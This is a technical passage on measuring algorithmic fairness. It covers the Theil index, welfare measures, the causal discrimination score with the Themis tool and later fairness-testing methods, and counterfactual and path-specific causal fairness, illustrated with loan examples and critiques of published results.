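One classifier can score as fairer than another on the Theil index no matter how much less accurate it is. If only one applicant in a hundred would repay, refusing everyone is 99% accurate and accepting everyone is 1% accurate, but accepting everyone still scores as fairer.

The applicants in this example all have the same record, so refusing everyone and accepting everyone both treat similar people identically. The lottery gives them equal chances but unequal decisions, and it still scores better on the index than refusing everyone. The scores here reflect chance variation in the labels and the index's small penalty for false positives.

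*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that for models whose predicted probabilities are right on average, higher accuracy reduces the total unfairness to be divided among several group fairness measures. This doesn't conflict with the earlier result, because accepting everyone amounts to predicting that all will repay when only 20% will, and the identity doesn't cover such models.

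### The threshold experiments

Speicher and colleagues tested how far this happens with real data by training three standard classifiers (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest) and varying how many people each one accepted. The Adult data, after they removed the smallest racial groups, covered 44,434 people with 11 features. The COMPAS data covered 5,786 defendants with 5 features. For each dataset, they trained on 70% of the data, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

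Each classifier ranked people by their estimated chance of having the good label. The researchers then moved a threshold from 0, where everyone is accepted, to 1, where everyone is refused, recording accuracy and the index with α = 2 at each threshold. For comparison, they included an "oracle" with access to the true labels.

As the threshold rose, the oracle's accuracy and fairness improved together until the threshold equaled the share of people with bad labels, about 0.75 on Adult and 0.45 on COMPAS, where the oracle was perfectly accurate and the index was 0. Above that threshold, both got worse. The real classifiers' accuracy also improved and then declined, but their index kept rising, so their fairest setting, as measured by the index, was close to accepting everyone.

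We can calculate the two ends of these curves from the shares of good and bad labels alone.

| Dataset and decision | Accuracy | Index with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, accept everyone | 25% | 0.031 |
| Adult, refuse everyone | 75% | 0.167 |
| COMPAS, accept everyone | 55% | 0.059 |
| COMPAS, refuse everyone | 45% | 0.611 |

When tuned for accuracy on COMPAS, the three classifiers were between 65% and 67% accurate and had index values from 0.134 to 0.151. Releasing every defendant would have been about ten percentage points less accurate, but its index value would have been less than half as high. Among the classifiers, the most accurate (the support vector machine) had the highest index value and the least accurate (the random forest) had the lowest, though the differences are small.

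Jin and colleagues also tested the trade-off by training models to be as accurate as possible while keeping the index below a limit. They repeated this with α at 0, 1 and 2 on Adult, COMPAS, and datasets on law students and Dutch workers. Error generally fell as they loosened the limit. They concluded that making a model fairer in this sense reduces its accuracy, and that the trade-off is more sensitive when α is low.

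### Choosing the benefits and α

Changing the benefits is one way to avoid rewarding a model for accepting everyone. Besides a benefit that counts only who gets a loan, Speicher and colleagues suggest one that is 1 for any correct decision and 0 for any mistake, which they use to express a group fairness notion. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues lowered the benefit of a false positive to 1.5 in their experiments. One could also set it to 0.5, below the benefit of a deserved refusal, to account for the harm of default.

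The next table gives the Theil index of four rules for the twenty applicants under each choice.

| Benefits | Label-copying | Single-threshold | Accept-all | Reject-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (false positive 2) | 0 | 0.139 | 0.057 | 0.693 |
| False positive 1.5 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| False positive 0.5 | 0 | 0.122 | 0.057 | 0.693 |
| Correct 1, any mistake 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
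| Accepted 1, refused 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | Undefined |

The accept-all model beats the single-threshold model under the standard benefits but scores much worse if every mistake has a benefit of 0. In that case the index equals minus the logarithm of the accuracy, so it ranks models exactly as accuracy does and adds no information. If the benefit depends only on acceptance, the accept-all model gets a perfect score of 0, while a model that copies the labels scores 0.693.

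Accept-all also has the same index whether a false positive is worth 2 or 0.5. In both cases, half the applicants have twice as much benefit as the other half, and the index doesn't depend on which half has more. An analyst who lowered the value from 2 to 0.5 after deciding that unaffordable loans hurt people would see no change in the score. *Facets of Disparate Impact* (2025) keeps this information by subtracting a group's average label from its average prediction and keeping the sign, so a negative result indicates an unjust lack of benefit and a positive one an unjust surplus.

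The choice of α also determines how much a false negative counts relative to a false positive. For a model that is otherwise nearly perfect, one false negative adds about 2.6 times as much to the Theil index as one false positive. With α = 2 they add the same amount, and with α = 3 the false positive adds twice as much. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one lender wrongly accepts twenty applicants in a hundred, and another wrongly refuses five in a hundred. The Theil index is slightly lower for the first lender, at 0.049 against 0.051. With α = 2 the first lender scores 0.056 and the second 0.026.

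Jin and colleagues recommend a low α because they proved a limit on how far the index in a sample can be from its value in the whole population, and this limit is tighter when α is low. The limit is also tighter when the benefit of a correct decision is large compared with the gap between outcomes, so they recommend a high ratio between the two. But they warn that an extreme ratio makes the index so small that unfairness becomes hard to detect.

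This is a good argument about sampling error, but it doesn't settle how bad each mistake is. The proof requires even a false negative to have a benefit of at least 1, so it doesn't cover the standard values of 0, 1 and 2. Raising the benefits to 9, 10 and 11 meets the requirement, but a false negative then counts only about 1.07 times as much as a false positive in the Theil index, down from 2.6 times. A lender who made that change to get a steadier estimate would also have decided, perhaps without noticing, that refusing a creditworthy applicant is hardly worse than lending to someone who will default.

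*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) proposes first asking which mistake affects people's welfare more. In medicine, according to the paper, missed diagnoses will usually do more harm than false alarms, at least when further tests follow the prediction. The paper uses this question to choose between group measures, but it could also guide the choice of benefits in the Theil index, and it seems a sounder basis for that choice than a library's default settings.

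### Equality at a low level

Because equal benefits always score 0, a model that makes the same mistake about everybody gets a perfect score. This requires everybody to have the same true label, which seldom happens in real populations, but a model can also score close to 0 when it is wrong about nearly everybody. If 99% of applicants would default and a lender accepts them all, the Theil index is 0.0015. A lender that wrongly refuses two applicants in a thousand, and makes no other mistakes, scores 0.0020, so the index rates the first lender as fairer even though it is wrong about 99% of its applicants.

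If a classifier wrongly refuses everyone, the index is undefined under the standard benefits. With benefits of 9, 10 and 11 instead, everyone receives 9 and the index is 0, a perfect score.

The levelling-down objection to equality is that making everyone equally badly off counts as an improvement. Heidari and colleagues illustrate it with two models for five people. One gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and the other gives 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Four people are better off under the second model and the fifth loses only 2.5%, but the Theil index is 0 for the first model and 0.016 for the second, so the first counts as fairer.

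They suggest choosing as if from behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which one doesn't know which person one will be. Their measure raises each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and averages the results. It goes up whenever someone gains and nobody loses, and because each extra unit of benefit counts for less, it still favours the more equal of two models with the same mean. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) shows that the two approaches are closely related, since multiplying the mean benefit by one minus the Atkinson index, another inequality measure, gives a measure of welfare. With a common setting of that index, the equal model has a welfare of 0.80 and the unequal one 0.99.

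Maximising welfare alone would always favour accept-all, because welfare is highest when everyone gets the good outcome. With Heidari and colleagues' benefits and a power of 0.8, accept-all scores 1.19 for the twenty applicants, while the error-free label-copying rule scores 1.00. Heidari and colleagues therefore minimise prediction error while requiring welfare to stay above a chosen minimum, so someone must decide how high that minimum should be.

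In practice the two approaches often agree. When Heidari and colleagues compared five classifiers on COMPAS, welfare and the Atkinson index ranked them identically, because the classifiers had similar mean benefits, between 0.89 and 0.97. The rankings are more likely to diverge when one model's mean benefit is much higher than another's, so an analyst who reports the Theil index should also report the mean benefit.

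## The causal discrimination score: changing only the protected attribute

The causal discrimination score compares a model's decision about an invented person with its decision about a copy of that person in which only the protected attribute has been changed. Unlike consistency and the Theil index, it doesn't require records of real people.

Galhotra and colleagues treat a program as a function that takes a fixed list of attributes, each with a finite set of possible values, and returns yes or no. The set of possible inputs contains every combination of values. For a chosen attribute, or a chosen set of attributes, the score is

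$$\frac{\text{inputs for which some change in the chosen attributes alone flips the output}}{\text{all possible inputs}}.$$

A score of 0.13 for race would mean that changing only race alters the decision for 13% of possible applicants. Every combination of attributes counts equally, including combinations that few or no real people have.

The definition requires only that some change to the attribute flips the output, which matters when the attribute has many values. Suppose a lender's form lists 42 countries, and the lender accepts applicants from all but one. Any applicant's decision would flip if the country on their form were changed to or from the excluded one, so the score for country is 1. If we instead replaced each applicant's country with a different one at random, only about 5% of decisions would change. A score near 1 therefore doesn't show that the program treats most people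 badly.

### Biases that cancel in the group rates

The group discrimination score is the highest acceptance rate of any group minus the lowest. If a program accepts 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green ones, its group discrimination score for race is 0.42. For race and age together, the tester compares every combination, such as purple applicants under 40 and green applicants over 40.

Opposite biases can cancel in these rates. Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, give a short loan program that shows how.

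| Income | Green and orange applicants | Applicants of other races |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50,000 dollars | Refuse | Approve |
| 50,000 to 100,000 dollars | Approve | Refuse |
| Above 100,000 dollars | Approve | Approve |

If the three income brackets are the only ones on the form, the program accepts two thirds of the possible applicants of every race, and its group discrimination score for race is 0. But the outcome depends on race in two of the three brackets, so the causal discrimination score is 2/3. Angell and colleagues estimated it at 66.9% from random tests.

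The same thing happens with the loan software that accepts the 30% of green applicants with the most savings and a random 30% of purple applicants. The acceptance rates are equal, but the causal discrimination score is about 0.42, assuming the software always gives the same answer to the same application. At the savings levels where every green applicant gets a loan, 70% of the purple counterparts don't, which adds 0.21 to the score. At the lower levels, no green applicant gets a loan but 30% of the purple counterparts do, which adds the other 0.21.

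### No labels and no metric, but access to the model

The causal discrimination score only compares two outputs of the same program with each other. Testers therefore don't need an oracle, the source of correct answers used to check ordinary software, and can use the score where true labels are missing or biased. But the score ignores accuracy, so a program that makes the same mistake about everyone scores 0.

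The score also needs no expert to design a similarity metric. In effect, it uses a fixed one, in which the distance between two inputs is 0 if they differ only in the protected attribute and 1 otherwise. With this metric, a yes/no program satisfies the Lipschitz condition exactly when its causal discrimination score is 0. The metric leaves little room for dispute, but it is very narrow. Two applicants whose savings differ by one level are at the maximum distance, so a difference in their outcomes does not count towards the score.

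The tester must be able to run the program on invented inputs and needs a schema, which lists the attributes and their possible values, but doesn't need the source code. A regulator with only a spreadsheet of a bank's past decisions can look up what happened to a purple applicant, but not what would have happened if the same applicant had been listed as green.

The schema affects the score. The tool that Angell and colleagues describe handles only attributes with separate categories, so a tester must first divide income into brackets. Splitting the top bracket of their loan program in two would lower the score from 2/3 to 1/2 without any change to the program, because race would then decide the outcome in two of the four brackets.

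The definition also assumes that a program always gives the same output for the same input. If a program chose each output by tossing a fair coin, two runs would disagree half the time. Testing an attribute with two values would then give a score of about 0.5, even though the program ignored that attribute.

### Estimating the score with Themis

Running a program on every possible input is seldom practical. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, count between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion possible inputs for the datasets they use. Galhotra and colleagues therefore built Themis, a tool that estimates the score from a random sample. It works as follows:

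1. Draw an input by giving each attribute a random value from its list, and run the program on it.
2. Run the program on the variants of that input, which match it in everything except the chosen attributes.
3. Stop at the first variant with a different output and count the input as discriminatory. If every variant gets the same output, don't count it.
4. Repeat with new inputs until the margin of error is small enough.

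Themis also stores every output so that it never has to run the same input twice. If p is the share of discriminatory inputs so far and r is the number of inputs drawn, the margin of error is

$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}},$$

where z depends on the desired confidence and is 2.576 for 99%. Setting the margin to 0.05 and solving for r gives

$$r = p(1-p)\left(\frac{2.576}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 2654\,p(1-p).$$

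The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so the worst case requires 664 inputs. If the score is near 0.1, about 240 are enough. The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so 664 random draws estimate the score as precisely for quadrillions of possible inputs as for millions.

Each draw can take many runs, however. An attribute with two values has only one variant to check, but testing attributes together can require many more. The Adult income data have 5 races and 42 native countries (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026, *FairLint-DL*), so testing race and country together requires checking up to 209 variants for each draw.

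The margin formula is unreliable when no input has flipped yet, because p and the margin are then both 0, even after a single draw. Themis therefore must make a minimum number of draws before stopping. With a minimum of 50, a program with a true score of 0.08 would still show no flips about 1.5% of the time, which is more than the 1% that a 99% confidence level should allow.

### Why the score can't fall below the group score

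Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding attributes to the chosen set can never lower the exact score. For example, changing only race is still allowed when the set contains both race and gender, so every input that counts towards the score for race also counts towards the score for both.

A tester may not know in advance which combinations of attributes to check, and the 20 attributes of the German credit data form more than a million possible sets. Once Themis finds a set whose score exceeds a chosen threshold, it can skip every larger set that contains it. With a threshold of 75%, this reduced the number of tests by a factor of 148 on average, but a few very large reductions raised that average considerably. The geometric mean was 26, and for some systems the factor was only 1.2.

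The same property means a high score for a large set of attributes may be harmless. If the set includes every attribute, any program that accepts at least one input and refuses another scores 1, however fair it is.

The other property is that the causal discrimination score is never lower than the group discrimination score for the same attributes. To see why, put inputs that match in everything except the chosen attributes into one bundle. Because the inputs include every combination of values, each bundle has exactly one member from each group. Let aⱼ be the decision, 1 or 0, for bundle j's member of the group with the highest acceptance rate, and bⱼ the decision for its member of the group with the lowest. With N bundles,

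$$\text{group score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(a_j-b_j) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}|a_j-b_j| \;\le\; \text{causal score}.$$

Differences in opposite directions can cancel in the first sum, as they can in the mean version of consistency, but not in the second. The last step holds because every bundle with two different decisions counts in full towards the causal score. If an attribute has two values and all the differences favour the same group, the two scores are equal.

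The proof depends on every bundle having a member from every group, which seldom happens in a dataset of real people. Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, calculated both scores for neural networks on people from standard datasets instead of on all possible inputs. For gender in the Adult data, the causal score was 0.103 and the group score was 0.249. The men and women in these data also differ in other ways, such as occupation and working hours, so their acceptance rates can differ widely even if changing gender alone alters few decisions.

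### The scores of the five rules

In the example of the twenty applicants, an input consists of a group, a savings level and a postcode, so there are 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 possible inputs. The twenty applicants cover half of them, because nobody lives in the other group's postcode.

| Rule | Causal score | Group score, all 40 inputs | Group score, the twenty applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
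| Single-threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Accept-all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject-all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under label-copying, changing the group flips the decision only at savings levels 4 to 7. These levels contain 16 of the 40 inputs, so the causal discrimination score is 0.4. All the flips favour group A, so the group score is also 0.4.

The postcode rule ignores the group column, so its causal score is 0. It makes the same decisions as label-copying on the twenty applicants, so it has the same group score there. On all 40 possible inputs, its group score is 0 because half of each group has A's postcode. The theorem therefore holds on the full set of inputs but fails on the twenty applicants.

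### The test of twenty systems

Galhotra and colleagues trained twenty classifiers, each on either the Adult income data or the German credit data, and tested them with Themis. Twelve came from four published methods for avoiding discrimination by race or gender. The other eight came from four standard methods, including logistic regression, that aren't designed to avoid discrimination. The table shows four of the classifiers trained on Adult.

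| Classifier | Race, group | Race, causal | Gender, group | Gender, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, trained to be fair on gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Naive Bayes, trained to be fair on race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Logistic regression, trained to be fair on race | 2.10% | 1.13% | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Logistic regression, standard | 0.02% | 2.80% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

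The decision tree accepts men and women at almost the same rate, as its designers intended, but changing gender alone flips 11.27% of its decisions. Among pairs of inputs that differ only in gender, the tree favours one gender in about 5.9% and the other in about 5.4%. These biases mostly cancel, so the overall acceptance rates differ by only 0.52 percentage points.

The tree also has a causal score of 38.40% for race, which it was not trained to treat fairly. The naive Bayes classifier shows the reverse pattern, with almost no discrimination by race and a great deal by gender. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that avoiding discrimination on one attribute may create it on another. The decision-tree results call for some caution because they had to write the method themselves when the original code was not available, although they checked that their version reproduced the published results.

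The standard methods often scored lower than the methods designed for fairness. On Adult, none of the four standard methods exceeded 0.32% for gender or 2.80% for race. Other kinds of model may not score this low. Zhang and Sun's neural networks, also trained on Adult without any fairness method, had causal scores of 10.3% for gender and 11.7% for race, though these were measured on people in the dataset instead of random inputs.

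Galhotra and colleagues then looked at combinations of attributes. One standard classifier had a causal score of 0.05% for race alone but 98.1% for race and country together. Country is not among the sensitive attributes they list as scoring at least 5% on their own for this classifier.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Fix all of an applicant's other details and arrange the possible decisions in a grid, with a row for each of the 5 races and a column for each of the 42 countries. If the grid contains both acceptances and refusals, there are two possibilities. Either some row contains both, in which case changing the country flips every input in that row, which is a fifth of the grid. Or each row is uniform but the rows differ, in which case changing the race flips every input in the grid. Over all the grids, this gives

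$$\text{score for both} \le \text{score for race} + 5\times\text{score for country}.$$

If the score is 98.1% for country and race together and 0.05% for race alone, the score for country must be at least 19.6%. So either the list omits country or one of the figures is wrong. Even if each figure were off by five percentage points, the discrepancy would remain.

A second oddity is that the causal score is lower than the group score in seven of the published comparisons, which the theorem rules out for exact values. For example, the fair-on-race logistic regression has a causal score of 7.20% and a group score of 8.90% for gender. Themis estimates both scores from random inputs, so sampling error is the obvious explanation. Sampling error also tends to raise the group score, because subtracting the lowest estimated rate from the highest turns random errors into an apparent gap.

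Whether sampling error explains the whole discrepancy depends on the sample size. Galhotra and colleagues state a margin of 0.05 at 99% confidence for their experiment on skipping sets of attributes, but none for these scores. With that margin, a gap of 1.7 percentage points would be unremarkable. However, the results also include a causal score of 0.01%, which requires more than 6,000 random inputs, since a single flip among fewer inputs would round to a higher percentage.

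If each estimate used about 6,700 inputs and the classifiers accepted about half of them, the typical random error in the difference between the two scores would be about 0.9 points. The largest of the seven gaps is a little under twice that. If the true scores are equal, one or two gaps this large among about thirty comparisons are not surprising, so sampling error can explain all seven unless the samples were several times larger.

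### From measuring discrimination to searching for it

Random sampling works well for estimating the share of discriminatory inputs, but it is slow at finding examples of them. If one possible input in 10,000 is discriminatory, Themis needs 10,000 draws on average to find one. Developers want many examples so they can locate a fault or retrain the model. *Fairness Testing: A Comprehensive Survey and Analysis of Trends* (Chen et al., 2022) describes how researchers turned to directed searches for this reason.

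Most of these searches have two phases. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced this pattern with a tool called Aequitas. It first draws random inputs until it finds some whose decision flips when the protected attribute changes. It then makes small changes to their other attributes, such as raising or lowering one value by a single step, and checks whether the decisions for the new inputs flip too. This assumes that models usually respond similarly to similar inputs, so discriminatory inputs should cluster. Retraining on some of the discriminatory inputs reduced their share by up to 94%.

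Up to 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory, but the tool is designed to search where such inputs are common, so this figure is not a causal discrimination score of 0.7. Udeshi and colleagues used uniform random sampling, as in Themis, to estimate the share among all possible inputs.

For neural networks, a tester with access to the model's internals can use gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses gradients to move inputs towards the boundary between yes and no decisions, where changing race or gender is most likely to change the decision. On tabular data, this method found about 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as earlier tools in the same time.

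*NeuronFair* (2021) focuses its search on the neurons that respond most to the protected attribute. It reports that, on average, 36.12% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory, compared with 17.62% for Aequitas on the same datasets. The difference reflects how well each tool searches, so neither percentage measures how much a model discriminates.

Other tools, such as the one in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), search for one pair of inputs that differ only in protected attributes and get different outputs. Such a pair proves that the causal discrimination score is above 0, but does not show whether it is 0.0001 or 0.5. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) makes the related criticism that test generators usually report that discriminatory cases exist without giving statistical evidence about differences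 between groups.

Recent work mostly continues to search for examples of discrimination. Du and Chen say the goal of fairness testing is to find as many discriminatory inputs as possible. Their method, CausalFT, identifies the ordinary attribute that the protected one affects most, and it improved existing generators in 93% of 1,296 test cases. But it relaxes the definition by accepting pairs that differ in both attributes. A change in the prediction could then come from the ordinary attribute alone, so its counts aren't comparable with those of a test that changes only race or gender.

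*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Remi, a tool that tries to explain the flips and block them. Remi learns simple rules that describe where a model's decisions flip, such as within a particular range of ages and prior offences. When a new case falls into such a region, the system can pass it to a person instead of deciding automatically. This reduced neural networks' discriminatory decisions by 40% to 70%. When Remi changes the protected attribute, it also changes details that depend on it, such as "husband" to "wife" when the attribute is sex.

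Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. *GenFair* (2025) generates 3,000 test sentences from 15 templates with gaps for sensitive attributes. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026) argues that current methods rely on narrow benchmark datasets and fixed definitions of fairness, which leave some groups out of the tests. For instance, a model that handles a dialect badly can pass if no test sentence uses that dialect.

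Some newer tools replace the count of flips with a graded measure, which can change what the result means. FairLint-DL, which Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari built for code editors, trains a neural network on a dataset and tests that network. For each person, it averages the predicted probabilities over all values of the protected attributes and calculates the entropy of the average, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0 to 1 bit. It labels anyone above 0.1 bits as a case of discrimination. On the German credit dataset, it labeled every person tested this way, although on average the lowest acceptance probability across the protected values was 94% of the highest.

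By the printed formula, however, a model that ignored the protected attributes and gave everyone a 70% chance of good credit would score 0.88 bits per person. Any average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7% gives a score above the limit, so the measure can wrongly flag an uncertain model as discriminatory. The 70% model would have a causal discrimination score of 0, because changing age or sex would not alter any of its decisions.

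## What changing one attribute leaves out

The postcode rule has a causal discrimination score of 0 and the label-copying rule 0.4, yet they make the same decisions for all twenty applicants. Both refuse a loan to the member of group B at savings level 5. If we change the group on this person's form to A, the label-copying rule grants the loan. The postcode rule still refuses, because it reads only postcode and savings, which have not changed.

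The causal discrimination score therefore detects only the direct use of a protected attribute. Galhotra and colleagues suggest that Themis, their testing tool, could have found the discrimination in Amazon's choice of same-day delivery areas before the launch. But Amazon's software did not explicitly consider race, so changing only race could not have changed its output, and its score for race would have been 0.

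A tester who suspects a proxy can change it together with the protected attribute. If both group and postcode may change, the postcode rule scores 0.4, the same as label-copying. This works only for proxies the tester already knows about, and it counts uses of the proxy that have nothing to do with the group. An insurer that refused to cover houses on a flood plain would score above 0 for race and postcode together, even if people of every race lived there in equal proportions.

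### Inputs that describe nobody

The causal discrimination score counts every combination of attributes equally, so combinations that no real applicant has can raise it. Suppose a lender uses the single-threshold rule but also refuses any member of B who has A's postcode. None of the twenty applicants fits that description, so their decisions stay the same, but the score rises from 0 to 0.25. The extra clause is discriminatory and would apply to any member of B who moved to A's postcode, but 0.25 is not the share of customers it affects.

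The score can also understate a problem. A lender that treats the groups differently only at savings level 5 scores 0.1, whether 1% or 60% of its customers are at that level.

Random sampling produces more of these odd combinations when the attributes come from real data. The Adult income data list gender separately from family relationship, so about half of the generated husbands are women. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that attributes such as age and education are correlated, and that changing one without the other may produce unrealistic people.

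They therefore also define apparent discrimination, which is the group or causal score calculated on a chosen part of the input space, such as a bank's actual customers. The postcode rule's group score of 0.4 is an apparent score because it was calculated on the twenty applicants, and it reveals the proxy. But an apparent score depends on who the customers are. If older applicants have higher incomes and savings, a program that reads only income and savings will accept more of them and get an apparent group score above 0 for age. A narrow population can also hide discrimination. If all of a bank's customers were at savings level 8 or higher, label-copying would accept everyone and score 0.

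The causal version of the apparent score is harder to use because its definition, read literally, requires both the person and the altered copy to belong to the chosen population. No two of the twenty applicants differ only in group, because those with the same savings live in different postcodes, so all five rules score 0. If we allow invented copies, the label-copying rule returns to 0.4, but the postcode rule stays at 0. Themis gives no confidence level for apparent scores because their reliability depends on how well the chosen inputs represent real use.

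### Changing an attribute and everything it affects

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed a comparison that changes a person's group and everything that group membership causes. A decision is counterfactually fair to that person if it would have been the same with those changes.

To work out what would have changed, they use a structural causal model. It contains the observed variables, some background factors that no observed variable causes, and an equation that calculates each observed variable from its causes. In a simple model of the loan example, group determines postcode because of segregated housing, while savings depend only on a background factor of their own. For the member of B at savings level 5, the test of the postcode rule has three steps:

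1. Infer the background factors from what we know about the person. Savings at level 5 mean that the savings factor is 5.
2. Change the group from B to A and keep the background factors as they are.
3. Recalculate everything else. Savings stay at level 5, the postcode becomes A's, and the rule grants the loan.

The actual decision was a refusal, so the postcode rule fails the test. It fails for all eight applicants at levels 4 to 7, the same people whose decisions flip under label-copying. The single-threshold rule passes, because in this model changing the group does not change savings.

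The known facts often leave several values of the background factors possible, and the first step then gives a probability for each. The general requirement is

$$\Pr[\hat{y}_{a}(U)=1 \mid x, a] = \Pr[\hat{y}_{a'}(U)=1 \mid x, a],$$

where a is the person's actual group, a′ is any other group, x stands for the person's other attributes and U for the background factors. The left side is the chance of a loan with the person's actual group, and the right side is the chance if we set the group to a′. Both sides start from the same facts about the same person.

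A model always meets the requirement if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. In the example, the attribute affects postcode but not savings. Kusner and colleagues note that in many real problems, few of the observed variables qualify.

Sometimes a model has to use the protected attribute to be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that looks only at the car's colour overcharges them. Suppose each driver's score for preferring red equals their aggressiveness, plus 1 for members of that race. An insurer that subtracts the 1 from those members' scores recovers aggressiveness exactly and can then charge every driver according to real risk.

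The causal discrimination score gives the opposite result. Suppose the insurer refuses drivers above some cutoff. A rule based on car colour alone scores 0 because it does not use race. The corrected rule scores above 0 because changing only the race on a form changes whether the insurer makes the subtraction, and so can change the decision.

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach by predicting first-year grades in a survey of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that race and sex affect both admission test scores and earlier grades, so no observed input was safe to use. One of their models estimated each student's underlying knowledge and predicted from that. Another used only the parts of the test scores and earlier grades that race and sex didn't predict.

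| Model | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex removed | 0.894 |
| Parts of scores that race and sex don't predict | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were about 5% to 6% larger than those of the model with all features. Removing race and sex brought the ordinary model closer to counterfactual fairness but didn't achieve it.

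### Direct and indirect effects

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of the protected attribute on a decision as unfair. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) instead divides a gap between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The direct effect is what changes when only the attribute changes. The indirect effect runs through things the attribute influences, such as postcode. The spurious effect comes from factors associated with the attribute but not caused by it. The causal discrimination score responds only to direct effects.

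They illustrate the difference with admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. In a simplified model, men apply to the less selective of two departments 70% of the time and women 50% of the time. That department admits 80% of its applicants and the other admits 10%, regardless of gender, so the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women overall. In a rival model, the university ignores the department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women.

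The gap is 14 points in both models, but the university discriminates directly in only one of them. In the other, which has two departments, changing an applicant's gender and nothing else has no effect. Counterfactual fairness still fails there, because some women would have applied to the less selective department had they been men.

Many people would accept that outcome if the departments judge their applicants fairly. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that society may have given women the wrong incentives even if the university itself did not discriminate. American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which covers direct use of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group. A defendant can justify some practices that have a disparate impact as a business necessity.

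Someone has to decide which paths are justified. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court case about COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, in which a judge permits predictions based on age, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge but forbids the use of gender and juvenile offences. An analyst would have to measure the effect along each path separately. In the loan example, a lender might argue that postcode predicts the resale value of the houses it takes as security, and a court would have to weigh that against the history of redlining.

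In the 2025 workshop paper *CausalFairnessInAction*, Mahajan calculated these effects for a logistic regression on the Adult data. The model predicted a high income for women 20.3 percentage points less often than for men. The direct effect of gender accounted for 16.5 points and indirect effects, such as those through education and occupation, for 3.9.

Galhotra and colleagues' standard logistic regression on Adult had a causal discrimination score below 0.01% for gender. One possible reason for the contrast is that their model also had marital status and family relationship as inputs. Because the category "husband" already indicates gender, the model may have relied on these proxies and given little weight to gender itself, which would keep its score low. Galhotra and colleagues also tested invented people, whereas Mahajan analysed the people in the data.

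Mahajan's results for individuals are harder to accept. On the law-school data, white students' predicted grades were on average 0.978 higher than Black students', and the paper attributes the whole gap to direct and indirect effects of race. If so, changing a Black student's race and everything it affects should raise the predicted grade by about 0.978 on average. But the paper reports a change of only 0.001 and takes this as evidence of counterfactual fairness.

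### When effects cancel

Adding up the effects along all the causal paths can hide discrimination. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, women at a company perform one unit better than they would have as men, but the executive who sets salaries pays men one unit more for the same performance. Every woman gets the salary she would have got as a man, so the salaries are counterfactually fair. The executive is still underpaying women, and a test that changed only gender would detect this.

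The arithmetic is the same as in the insurer's correction for red cars, where a direct effect of race also cancels an indirect one. But car colour is a misleading sign of risk, while performance is what a salary is supposed to reward. Both cases are fair under counterfactual fairness and discriminatory under the causal discrimination score, so an analyst has to judge whether the mediating variable, here car colour or performance, measures something that people deserve credit for.

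### Can anyone check the causal model?

Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable" because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data include experiments on every variable. Two other models of the twenty applicants show how much the choice of equations can matter.

In the shared-cause model, where a person's grandparents settled determines both the person's group and their postcode. Group doesn't cause postcode, so changing the person's group leaves the postcode as it was.

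In the reversed-savings model, group determines postcode as before, and each person has a background factor from 1 to 10. Savings equal this factor for members of B and 11 minus the factor for members of A. Each group still has one person at every savings level, so the data look the same. But a member of B at level 5 would have been at level 6 as a member of A, and one at level 9 would have been at level 2.

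The next table gives the share of applicants whose decision would have been different in the other group.

| Rule | Group causes postcode | Shared cause | Reversed savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-copying | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Single-threshold | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Postcode | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Accept-all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject-all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kusner and colleagues answer the shared-cause model by arguing that causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too, so if race is protected, a mother's race should be as well. If we protect the place where the grandparents settled, the postcode rule fails again. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that the relevant causes are often unknown or unmeasured. For example, race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data, but the dataset has no variable that accounts for the association.

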